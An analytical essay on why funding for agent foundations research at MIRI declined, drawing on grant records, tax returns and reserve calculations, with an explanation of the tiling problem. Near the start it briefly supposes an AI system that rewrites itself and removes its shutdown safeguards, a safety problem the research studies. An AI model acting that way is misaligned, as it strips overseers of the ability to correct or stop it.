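# Why funding for agent foundations research fell: donors who withdrew or researchers who stopped asking

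## What agent foundations is, who paid for it, and the rival explanations of its decline

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are, how they ought to reason, and when one agent has good reason to trust another. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company, or a computer program. Researchers hope the work will provide a theoretical basis for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Much of it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long based in Berkeley, California, which made agent foundations a main focus in 2013 and employed the best-known team until June 2024.

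By then MIRI's largest donor had apparently made it no general-support grants (money a recipient may spend on anything) since 2020. Donors may have lost confidence in the research, or the people directing it may have lost confidence and stopped asking for money. The difference matters to anyone thinking of funding such work now. If donors turned away researchers who still believed in their work, a new donor might replace the missing money. If the leaders gave up while they still had money, their judgement is some evidence against the research.

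### A worked problem: the agent that can rewrite itself

An AI system built never to interfere when its operators want to shut it down might lose that safety property if it is capable enough to edit its own program or write a successor. Abram Demski, who worked on MIRI's team, calls this the tiling problem and treats it as the centre of his research. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski worries that designers whose system would remove its own safeguards are in effect fighting it, and must make sure it cannot remove them.

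*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes the question precise by splitting an agent into its successive moments of decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later one when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" when this trust holds, so that the properties repeat through time like tiles across a floor. The definition is relative to a particular range of possible modifications. It covers a set of properties because a safety property will rarely tile alone. Any argument that the agent will keep a safety property depends on other facts about how the agent decides, and those facts must also persist.

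A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows how an ordinary decision rule can fail. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100, or $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has come up heads, however, the agent can no longer win the $100, and if it reasons in the standard way, it keeps its $10. Before the toss, the agent would therefore rewrite itself to pay if it could. This means the standard rule does not "tile": an agent using it would choose to replace it, so a safety property that depends on the rule is no longer guaranteed to survive.

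*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that an agent can't decide whether to trust a smarter successor by working out its every action in advance, because an agent able to do that would already be as smart as the successor. Its trust has to rest on something more general.

Early work tried formal logic. Imagine an agent that acts only when it can prove the action safe, and that wants to build a successor on the same plan. To approve the successor it needs the principle that whatever the successor proves is true. The successor uses the same system of proof, so the agent is really being asked to accept that whatever it can prove itself is true. Here Löb's theorem gets in the way. Writing □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

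□(□P → P) → □P.

If a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can already prove P. An agent that accepted this implication for every P could therefore prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the opposite failure, the procrastination paradox, in which an agent trusts its future selves without grounds and puts a task off forever because it can always do it later.

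Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study agents that reason with probabilities, for which that logical obstacle does not arise in the same form. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In the coin puzzle, such an agent pays. Their simplest theorem covers a version that chooses a complete policy all at once. For any policy that includes self-editing, there is another that replaces each edit with an action that looks identical from outside but changes nothing, and has the unedited agent behave just as the edited one would have. If only outward behaviour affects the payoff, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never has a positive reason to edit itself.

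Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in a single calculation never has to trust a later self. A further theorem requires the agent to know only that its later choices will follow its own decision rule, but the theorem relies on strong assumptions. One is roughly that the agent can know how good its next chess move will be before finding it. Demski and colleagues say tiling theorems have a long way to go before they offer significant practical advice.

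Besides tiling, the 2014 agenda covered how an agent can model a world that contains it, how it should weigh actions it will not take, and how it should reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out. According to a later note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI retitled the agenda "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda it was starting.

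### Why there are no experiments

Most AI safety researchers study trained models, either by probing their internal workings or by changing their training and measuring how their behaviour changes. Agent foundations researchers mostly prove theorems. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes working days of reading mathematics, pacing about and trying to formulate and prove things. Altair finds it hard to think how an experiment would be relevant, arguing that the powerful agents the field studies did not exist and that existing models did not display the phenomenon. Altair compares this work to that of Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation without needing experiments.

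Soares and Fallenstein had made a related argument using chess. Before anyone could justify confidence in a practical chess program, someone had to describe the game as a branching tree of moves to search backwards through. The full tree is far too large for that description to yield a usable program, but it explains what a usable program approximates. They wanted the same for general intelligence, arguing that testing alone cannot show how a system will behave in situations its designers never imagined. *Abram Demski*, a mentor page from the research training programme MATS, adds that intelligent agents pose a further problem because they can deliberately break a pattern that held in every earlier observation.

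A sceptic's long reply to Altair's essay argues that most elegant mathematics never describes anything real, and that experiments are how anyone finds out whether a particular piece does. Humans and current AI models are both available for study, and the sceptic sees no reason to expect a theory of agency that explains nothing about either to hold for the first dangerous system. The sceptic also suggests that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise, which would make Turing a poor guide to what to expect. Another commenter answered with a list of foundational ideas that began in pure thought, from Einstein's work on simultaneity to information theory, and pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too.

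Neither list settles the dispute, which bears directly on funding. A donor to experimental work can look at a measured result. Soares (2018) conceded in *2018 update* that outsiders would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. A field judged this way depends heavily on the confidence of a few donors or research directors.

### MIRI's changes of direction and the people who paid

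From 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations. In 2017 it began a separate, mostly unpublished programme that relied on software engineering, to look for a replacement for the methods behind modern machine learning. Soares said the staff wrote code, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions about alignment. The agent foundations research continued alongside this work.

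MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", and the leaders began looking for other plans. Agent foundations research continued, and the same update named two pieces of theory as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of modelling the boundary between agent and world, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one can consider. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, though MIRI did not try to enlarge it. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. The team left at the end of June 2024.

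Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest funder of AI safety over these years and supplied roughly two-thirds of the support MIRI reported receiving in 2020. Most of the money it directs belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, largely finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes mostly small grants to individuals and projects, so it is a natural place for a theorist without an employer to apply.

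### What "decline" might mean

"Funding fell" can mean that agent foundations received fewer dollars, that fewer people had a salary or grant to work on it, or that it received a smaller share of AI safety funding. One of these can happen without the others.

Dollars are the hardest to count. A general-support grant to MIRI in 2019 paid for theorists, the engineers of the 2017 programme and the office, and no public record shows how much went to each. A large drop in MIRI's income might therefore reflect the end of the engineering work, with no cut to the theorists' salaries, as seems to have happened for a while after 2020. Counting researchers avoids that difficulty and gives a clear date for the decline, the end of June 2024. But it can also mislead, because a researcher may leave a payroll but stay in the field on a later grant. Demski's *Understanding trust project update* (2026), for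 example, reports grants and donations covering 2025 and 2026.

Theorists' share of a field can fall even when nobody has refused them anything. If a field grows from fifty people to two hundred while the same ten theorists stay on at the same pay, their share drops from 20 per cent to 5.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Funder withdrawal is the claim that money fell because donors lost confidence and so refused or ended support. Researcher retreat is the claim that the people doing or directing the work stopped believing in it and stopped asking for money. A common cause is the possibility that fast progress in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, discouraged both donors and researchers by making slow theoretical work look unlikely to finish in time. Dilution is the possibility that other kinds of safety research simply grew faster.

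| | Applications | Refusals | Reserves (money in hand) | Order of events | Those who keep applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Funder withdrawal** | Continue | Rise, or grants lapse without renewal | Run low before the work is cut | Donors move first | Mostly fail |
| **Researcher retreat** | Stop | Few | Ample when the work ends | Leaders lose belief first | Still find money |
| **Common cause** | Thin out | Rise somewhat | Could be high or low | Both sides cool after visible advances in AI | Find fewer willing donors |
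| **Dilution** | Hold steady | No more than before | Hold steady | No clear break | Get about what they used to, while other fields get more |

Dilution is at most a partial explanation of the decline. It can explain why agent foundations' share of funding fell, but not why a particular team lost its jobs in a particular month.

The common-cause explanation is harder to separate from the others because it would explain both why funders withdrew and why researchers retreated. Some evidence supports it for researchers. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter linked its leaders' pessimism about the team's work to the speed of AI progress. Later that year, Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else still working on tiling, which he attributed partly to people expecting powerful AI soon. The explanation also needs evidence that the same cause affected funders. If donors became less interested for an unrelated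 reason, such as a low opinion of the results, then funders and researchers had separate reasons for pulling back.

Some of these predictions are weak tests. A missing application fits researcher retreat, but it also fits a donor who said privately that an application would fail. Refusals seldom become public. Healthy reserves count against the idea that MIRI ran out of money, though a charity that expects its main donor to leave may preserve its reserves by cutting spending early. Dates can mislead too, because donors and research directors tend to announce a change of mind some time after it happens. The most useful test is probably what happened to those who kept applying, because it doesn't require guessing what MIRI would have received had it asked. But that test is also imperfect, because the people who persist may be the strongest applicants or those with the fewest other options.

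### MIRI as employer and paymaster

A table of this kind can't fully separate donors who withdrew from researchers who retreated, because MIRI's leaders filled both roles. Outside donors gave money to MIRI, and its leaders decided how much of it went to agent foundations. According to the June 2024 newsletter, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team and "sponsored" it within the organisation. When they lost hope in the work, the people directing the research retreated, and the researchers on the team lost their funder as a result.

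In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" its agent foundations team, that he had been out of a job for a little over a month, and that he had been applying for grants without success so far. He still believed in the research and meant to continue much the same work, so his account does not fit the explanation that researchers stopped asking for funding.

MIRI's leaders considered separating the two roles through fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers money for a separate group. The team would have become independent and relied on restricted funding, meaning money donors gave only for its work, while MIRI handled its accounts. Its income would have shown directly how much outside donors valued agent foundations. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a research group, but the leaders decided to part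 ways with the team instead, and the researchers approached those donors as individuals.

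## What the funders' grant records show

Donors' records show when MIRI received large grants and roughly when those grants stopped. Open Philanthropy made four general-support grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, totaling $14,606,250. Each provided more money per year than the one before.

Open Philanthropy first granted MIRI $500,000 in 2016, about a quarter of MIRI's annual spending at the time. In October 2017 it awarded $3.75 million over three years and said it now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists the next award as $2,652,500 over two years, dated February 2019 and including a top-up from that November. Open Philanthropy made its last and largest grant, $7,703,750, in February 2020. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2018) also lists $150,000 from June 2018 for stipends and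 guidance to programmers considering a move into AI safety. MIRI could spend that money only on retraining, so it falls outside the general-support total.

### Award dates and payment dates

Grant databases usually enter a multi-year award under a single date. The 2020 grant therefore appears as $7.7 million in one year and nothing in the next, although MIRI expected the money over two years. MIRI (2020) did the conversion when it announced the grant. Open Philanthropy still owed it about $1.06 million, the second half of the 2019 grant, and adding that to the new award gave

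($7.70 million + $1.06 million) ÷ 2 = $4.38 million a year

for 2020 and 2021, or roughly 60 per cent of the budgets MIRI predicted for those years.

Figures for payments before 2020 are partly estimates. If $1.06 million was half of the original 2019 grant, that grant was about $2.12 million and the November top-up about $530,000. MIRI's sum for 2020 and 2021 includes nothing from the 2017 grant, which suggests that all three years of that grant had arrived by the end of 2019. The following comparison of the two ways of dating the money assumes equal instalments and a top-up that arrived at once.

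| Year | General support awarded by Open Philanthropy | General support paid (estimates before 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | $1.25 million |
| 2018 | None | $1.25 million |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | $2.84 million |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | $4.38 million |
| 2021 | None | $4.38 million |
| 2022 | None found | None found |

Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI collapsed after 2020 if grants are counted by award date, but its payments in 2021 matched those in 2020, the highest of any year, and didn't fall until 2022. Counting by award date also shows no support in 2018, when Open Philanthropy was probably paying MIRI about $1.25 million.

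The choice of dates also changes the order of events. Open Philanthropy made its last award to MIRI in 2020, the year MIRI's leaders gave up on the 2017 programme, but a full year of its money was still to come. MIRI's largest funder was paying more than ever when the leaders made their decision, so a loss of income can't have forced it, though they might have heard privately that the grant wouldn't be renewed. The decision concerned the 2017 programme, so it doesn't show when, or whether, they stopped believing in agent foundations.

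Open Philanthropy usually added money before its existing grants ran out. It made the February 2019 grant with more than a year and a half left on the three-year award of 2017, topped it up nine months later, and made the 2020 grant a year before the 2019 one was due to end. If it had continued this way, it would have made another award during 2021. Whatever happened between the donor and the institute therefore probably happened in 2021 or early 2022, but the grant records don't show more precisely when.

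MIRI had also become more dependent on Open Philanthropy, whose share of its budget went from about a quarter in 2016 to a target of half in 2017 and about 60 per cent in 2020. But MIRI still counted about $2 million from its other supporters in 2020, roughly its entire budget in 2016, when agent foundations was its main research focus. Costs had risen since 2016 and some of those supporters might have left too, but losing Open Philanthropy did not by itself make a small theory team unaffordable.

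### The smaller institutional funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund was one of three other institutions that supported MIRI in 2020. In the first half of the year it recommended $340,000 for MIRI: $280,000 from Jaan Tallinn, $40,000 from the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and $20,000 from the fund's own account. In the second half it recommended another $543,000 from Tallinn, for a total of $883,000. MIRI reported the second award as $563,000 and the year's total as $903,000, a difference too small to matter here.

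MIRI also announced $300,000 from the nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), though it had expected $600,000. The third institution was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose *April 2020* (2020) lists a $100,000 grant to MIRI for general support.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), BERI and LTFF all received money that came from Tallinn, so their grants should not be counted as three independent endorsements, nor the later absence of grants as three independent refusals. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, which had received it from Tallinn. Of the $1,183,000 that SFF and BERI together provided or recommended for MIRI in 2020, all but McCaleb's $40,000 seems to have come from Tallinn. SFF's table also lists $2,092,000 from Tallinn to LTFF in 2021. MIRI's institutional support came mainly from two fortunes, Moskovitz and Tuna's and Tallinn's.

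The people who evaluated MIRI for these funds were more varied than the donors. SFF relies on independent assessors and changes them regularly, so an applicant may do well in one round and badly in the next even if Tallinn's opinion has not changed.

SFF held six rounds from 2021 to 2023, and none produced a grant for MIRI's own work. It made a further grant of $54,000 in 2024 and a larger matching pledge in 2025. The three-year gap is not clear evidence that SFF had lost confidence in MIRI, because two rounds in late 2019 also produced nothing for MIRI itself, and SFF recommended $883,000 the following year. The later gap is longer and so harder to dismiss, but it began just after MIRI decided, in December 2020, to hold no winter fundraiser and to make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. MIRI may well have skipped SFF's rounds for the same reason.

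SFF's table lists MIRI as the receiving charity in 2021, 2022 and 2023, although SFF recommended nothing for MIRI's own work in those years. MIRI appears because it was the fiscal sponsor of AI Impacts, for which SFF recommended $303,000 in 2021, $546,000 in 2022 and $341,000 in 2023. This $1.19 million passed through MIRI's accounts, but none of it was available to the agent foundations team.

The table lists recommendations, which also makes it a weaker guide to income. SFF marks some of them as matching pledges, which it pays only if the organisation raises money elsewhere.

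### A co-funder who never paid

Open Philanthropy lists the 2020 grant at $7,703,750, while Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists it at $6,243,750. The $1,460,000 difference is the part that Open Philanthropy had expected to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Delo had agreed to provide money, initially around $5 million a year, for Open Philanthropy to direct towards long-term causes.

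Open Philanthropy ended the partnership after prosecutors charged Delo, and stated that it had never received any funding from him. Moskovitz and Tuna paid Delo's share of the grants Open Philanthropy had already promised, so MIRI received the full amount.

The higher figure is therefore correct both for what MIRI received and for what Moskovitz and Tuna spent. Adding up only Good Ventures' pages would understate their support by $1.46 million. A spreadsheet that combined both organisations' databases could count the same grant twice and wrongly show almost $14 million going to MIRI for 2020.

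Delo's legal trouble ended the partnership, so its end does not show that anyone had lost confidence in MIRI. The main funders covered the difference, which suggests that in 2020 they were content to give MIRI more than they had planned.

### What general support paid for

Open Philanthropy did not restrict any of these grants to agent foundations. It expected MIRI to spend the 2017 money mostly on salaries for researchers, research engineers and support staff. For the 2019 grant, it listed alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. In the 2020 write-up, it mentioned only MIRI's ongoing research and activities.

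The smallest grant, made in 2016, is most closely connected with agent foundations. All five results that Open Philanthropy reviewed before setting the amount belonged to that agenda. The 2020 grant was fifteen times as large, but by then the 2017 programme was MIRI's largest focus. Most of the growth in Open Philanthropy's support therefore came after MIRI had put its main effort into work other than agent foundations.

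If a tenth of Open Philanthropy's $4.38 million in 2021 supported the theorists, they received $438,000, less than the whole 2016 grant. In that case, its funding of agent foundations may hardly have grown in five years, while its funding of MIRI rose almost ninefold. If the theorists' share was a quarter, they received about $1.1 million, more than twice the 2016 grant. Open Philanthropy's records don't indicate which share is more likely.

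Even an exact breakdown would not show which work depended on a grant, because money from one donor frees up money from another. If Open Philanthropy's grants covered the engineers, MIRI could spend its other donations on theorists. When the grants ended, MIRI's leaders had to decide which work to protect. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2022, the first year with no known payment from Open Philanthropy, and left about two and a half years after the last instalment was due. Those dates do not fit an explanation in which the jobs ended as soon as the grant did, but the loss of funding could still have ended them later if MIRI lived on savings in between.

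### The search for a later grant

No Open Philanthropy grant to MIRI after the 2020 grant has been found. The best public evidence that there was none is a short list of related grants on Open Philanthropy's page for the 2019 award, as of July 2025. It shows the 2020 grant first, then the 2018 retraining grant and the 2017 general support grant. The list omits the 2016 grant, so it is probably limited to three entries, but it appears to run from newest to oldest, so a more recent grant should have been at the top.

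This makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy published a grant to MIRI between early 2020 and mid-2025. The organisation, now Coefficient Giving, may have added one to its database since. It may also have made grants to MIRI that it did not publish. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to funders, bases its Coefficient Giving figures on public grants and gives the non-public total as unknown. A secret renewal on the scale of 2020 seems improbable, since both sides had announced the earlier funding, but a missing database entry does not rule one out.

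For its 2026 round, SFF lists Moskovitz as a source of $674,000 for which MIRI is the receiving charity. The money is for AI Impacts and a research programme led by a former MIRI researcher, so it is not a return to general support for MIRI.

### What a missing grant can mean

Funders' published lists leave out applications, refusals and invitations that nobody sent. The effect on the question of decline is easiest to see by breaking total awards into three factors:

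total awards = number of applications × share that succeed × average grant.

Researcher retreat would mean that fewer people applied for grants, while funder withdrawal would mainly mean that funders accepted a smaller share of applications. Published award lists can't distinguish between the two because they show only how many applicants received money. Suppose ten theorists apply and funders accept 40 per cent of them, so that four receive money. If half the theorists stop applying and the acceptance rate stays the same, two receive money. Two also receive money if all ten apply and the rate falls to 20 per cent.

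When a grant total falls to zero, even the size of the drop doesn't show whether the funder refused or the researchers stopped asking, because either alone could have caused it. MIRI may have asked Open Philanthropy to renew its funding in 2021 and been refused, or it may never have asked.

A charity can also stop asking for money because it has enough, even if it has kept its donors and its staff still believe in the work. In 2016 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, told Open Philanthropy that he would spend no additional time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. By 2020 Open Philanthropy alone was giving MIRI more than that budget each year, but MIRI's costs had grown to more than $7.4 million that year, so Soares's threshold no longer applied.

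Open Philanthropy's staff investigated MIRI in 2016 and chose the grant amount themselves, and in 2019 and 2020 a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. A funder that makes large institutional grants this way may approach the institute first, so a year without an application is weak evidence of whether MIRI wanted funding.

An award also doesn't always mean that the recipient asked for it. The main rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) work from applications, so MIRI presumably applied in 2020. But since 2024 SFF has also had an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without receiving or requiring proposals, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

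LTFF's lists also have gaps. The fund explained in *Long Term Future Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021) that it could make anonymous grants and could refer applicants to private donors who need not report anything publicly. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (2024) that 25 grantees, who received $790,251 in total, asked for anonymity in the public reports during the eleven months to the end of that March. Another 13, who received $529,819 in total, asked that their grants not be publicly reported at all.

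Those thirteen received about $41,000 each on average. Grants of that size are far too small to have replaced Open Philanthropy's $4.38 million a year, but they could easily have paid a theorist's living costs for several months without LTFF's lists showing it. The lists are therefore weaker evidence about individuals' funding than about MIRI's.

### The record that would separate the explanations

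A few public documents show what an applicant wanted or what a funder considered and rejected. The most informative is Open Philanthropy's write-up of its 2016 grant to MIRI. Its staff considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Because they had doubts about agent foundations, they instead made a single grant of $500,000, which was $2.5 million less. An award list would show only a $500,000 grant from a new donor.

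BERI's 2020 grant to MIRI is a smaller example. Comparing the grant with MIRI's published forecast shows that MIRI received half of what it expected, but not why.

Funders could publish more data of this kind, since they already collect it. In its *November 2020* report (2020), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) said that applications had tripled since the previous round and that the number of high-quality ones, judged by its managers' average scores, had doubled. A fund that counts and scores applications could presumably sort them by subject too. Five years of such counts for agent foundations would show directly whether theorists had stopped applying or were being rejected more often. EA Funds, which runs LTFF, is now closing it and launching a Transformative AI Fund, so any such count would have to come from the files of a fund no longer active in the field.

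The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has gone further by publishing the amounts its assessors would have recommended beyond the $34.92 million that Tallinn was expected to provide (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). These amounts identify groups that asked for money, impressed the assessors and could have used more. They don't identify applicants whom the assessors disliked, and they were published too late to cover the years when MIRI's support declined.

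For MIRI, the useful record would be a short list of every request it made to Open Philanthropy after February 2020 and every approach Open Philanthropy made to it, with dates, amounts and answers. A refused renewal request would be strong evidence that the funder withdrew. An offer of money that MIRI declined would be even stronger evidence that MIRI pulled back. If MIRI made no request, that would suggest it pulled back only if Open Philanthropy had not privately warned it beforehand, so informal conversations matter as much as formal requests.

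That file would show why MIRI lost a donor, but explaining why agent foundations lost its funding would also require MIRI's internal budgets for 2020 to 2024, broken down by research programme. Open Philanthropy might have decided not to renew its grants because the engineering work had failed, while thinking no worse of the theorists than it had in 2016. The budgets would show whether the theorists' funding fell when the grants ended or held steady until MIRI's leaders decided to stop the work.

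## What MIRI's accounts and fundraising record show

MIRI's accounts show how much money it had left after Open Philanthropy's payments ended. US charities of its size must file a public annual return, Form 990, listing their income, spending and net assets (what they own minus what they owe). ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects MIRI's returns up to 2024. The 2025 figures below come from the latest audit, MIRI's *Financial Statements*, dated July 2026.

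| Year | Income ($ million) | Gifts and grants ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year's end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.76 | 4.55 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.63 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 25.77 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 1.60 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 1.20 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 0.60 | 6.51 | 15.24 |
| 2025 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.66 | 12.37 |

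Gifts exceed total income in 2021 because MIRI lost about $0.5 million when it sold assets that year. The audit also counts gains on investments MIRI still holds, which Form 990 leaves out of income. These gains added about $0.4 million in 2025.

MIRI has spent more than it received every year since 2021, and its net assets fell by 58 per cent between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025.

### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

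Two gifts in May 2021 made up most of MIRI's income that year. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave ether worth $4,378,159 (MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021)). Both donors had given to MIRI before.

The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025 onward. MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) compared this to a multi-year grant, but MIRI entered the whole sum as income in 2021, so the yearly figures are misleading in the same way as grants counted by award date. In 2022, MIRI recorded income of $1.9 million and spending of $5.3 million, but another $2.5 million of the gift became available that year, bringing the new money to $4.4 million. Counted this way, MIRI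 fell about $2.5 million short in both 2023 and 2024, half the gap in the table.

MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) does show a sharp fall in ordinary giving, however. Donations, excluding unusual grants, went from $5.3 million in 2021 to $1.6 million in 2022. That $3.7 million drop is less than the $4.38 million that Open Philanthropy was due to pay in 2021, so the end of that one grant could explain all of it.

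Much of what remained was for AI Impacts, the group whose money MIRI administered. Donors gave $1.2 million in 2023 but restricted $921,000 of it, and the fund balances in MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report* indicate that the restricted money was for AI Impacts. That leaves about $280,000 for MIRI itself. The same calculation for 2024, using MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025), gives about $286,000. In each year, new gifts for MIRI's own work were about 4 per cent of its spending.

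Open Philanthropy's grants may also have ended because the 2021 gifts made them less necessary, rather than because it lost confidence in MIRI. Together the two gifts equalled about four and a half years of Open Philanthropy's payments at the 2021 rate, and they arrived in the year a renewal would have been due. MIRI's leaders may have seen no need to ask for one. Open Philanthropy's staff may have thought their money would do more good at a charity that had not just received $20 million.

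The gifts arrived five months after MIRI announced that the 2017 programme had largely failed, so at least two wealthy donors had not given up on the institute. But the size of their gifts also depended on the price of cryptocurrency. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) notes that donors with cryptocurrency wealth have historically given the institute substantial support in boom years. Some of the rise and fall in MIRI's income may therefore reflect cryptocurrency prices more than donors' opinions of its research.

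### Years of reserves

Dividing net assets by a year's spending shows roughly how long MIRI could have continued without new income. For the end of 2022 the sum is

$23.76 million ÷ $5.33 million a year ≈ 4.5 years.

The table below repeats the calculation for later years. The last column applies a stricter test by leaving out all money with donor restrictions.

| End of year | Net assets ($ million) | That year's spending ($ million) | Years of reserves | Years without restricted money |
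|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 23.76 | 5.33 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 2023 | 19.66 | 6.88 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 2024, as MIRI projected | 16 | 5.6 | 2.9 | Not given |
| 2024, actual | 15.24 | 6.51 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 12.37 | 7.66 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The stricter test understates what MIRI could spend. At the end of 2023, $8.6 million of its $9.0 million in restricted money was left from the anonymous gift. MIRI could spend $2.5 million of that in 2024 and the rest from 2025, well before its other money would have run out.

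In an update at the end of 2024, MIRI said its projected $16 million was enough for "just over two years". This is shorter than the 2.9 years in the table because MIRI was hiring and expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. At that rate, $16 million would last 2.3 to 2.5 years, and further growth would shorten that.

MIRI's reserves shrank because of investment losses as well as spending. It kept a large part of them in shares, which lost $2.4 million in value during 2022, about two-fifths of the year's fall in net assets. Share prices later recovered, and the gains helped keep MIRI above its target of two years' reserves at the end of 2024.

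### What the agent foundations team cost

At the end of 2025, MIRI held $192,911 in a restricted fund for the Eisenstat Research Program. The accounts for the agent foundations team's last years at MIRI list no restricted fund for that work, so the team's cost can only be estimated.

According to its tax return, MIRI spent $4,895,175 in 2024 on pay, benefits and payroll taxes for 28 employees, an average of about $175,000 each. The average is rough because some of the 28 worked for only part of the year, which lowers it, while Eliezer Yudkowsky's pay of about $600,000 raises it. Scott Garrabrant's pay in 2023, the last full year before the team left, is a better guide to the cost of a senior theorist. ProPublica lists it at $206,638 including benefits, or about $220,000 once the employer's payroll taxes are added.

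The accounts don't give the size of the team, so the estimates below rest on assumptions. The low estimate assumes three people at the average cost and excludes overheads. The high estimate assumes six people at Garrabrant's cost and adds 17 per cent for overheads, the ratio of MIRI's support costs to its programme costs in 2023.

Low: 3 × $175,000 = $525,000 a year

High: 6 × $220,000 × 1.17 ≈ $1.5 million a year

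On these assumptions, the team accounted for between 8 and 22 per cent of MIRI's 2023 spending. Even a larger team of ten people would have cost about $2.6 million at the higher rate.

MIRI's pay figures for 2024 are a poor guide to the team's normal cost because they seem to include large payments to researchers as they left. MIRI reported $519,569 for Garrabrant and $302,026 for Abram Demski, although the team left at the end of June. These totals include "other compensation" of $222,834 for Garrabrant and $132,111 for Demski, while no other employee on the list received more than about $29,000 under that heading. MIRI does not label the money as severance, but severance would explain the amounts. If it was severance, closing the team saved little cash in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent shortage of money.

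### Whether a lack of cash could have closed the team

MIRI aims to hold at least two years of reserves. At the end of 2023, it had $19.7 million, and two years of spending at the current rate came to $13.8 million. The extra $5.9 million would have paid for agent foundations for almost four years on the high cost estimate and eleven on the low one, so MIRI could afford the team when they left in June 2024.

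MIRI's later spending also suggests that a lack of cash was not what limited its research. Its research spending fell from $5.1 million in 2023 to $3.2 million in 2024 and $1.8 million in 2025. Over the same years, its outreach spending rose from $0.9 million to $1.8 million and then $3.8 million. Total spending in 2025 was the highest since 2020. MIRI had also signed a new office lease, spent $281,572 fitting out the space, and raised Yudkowsky's reported pay from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023.

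Research spending fell by more than the team had cost, so other projects must have shrunk too. AI Impacts was one of them. The research category is also a poor measure of theoretical work, because it includes MIRI's governance research. All the publications MIRI named in its account of the 2024 research programme are about evaluating or regulating AI.

The best argument on the other side is that MIRI had good reason to be careful about long commitments when its leaders made the decision. New gifts for its own work were about $280,000 a year. MIRI's end-of-2024 update described its funding position as "much more uncertain" than in recent years. MIRI did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also pay for communications and policy. Earlier in 2024 it had expected its reserves to be below two years by December. Lower spending than planned and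 a good year for shares prevented that, but nobody could have counted on either in June.

MIRI's uncertainty about whether donors would pay for its new work was a better reason to postpone hiring than to close the theory team, since some of those donors had already paid for alignment research. If money had been the main concern, it would have been safer to keep the programme that had attracted donors and expand the new ones more slowly. Instead, the leaders expanded communications and governance while they closed the theory team, which suggests they thought the new work was a better use of the money.

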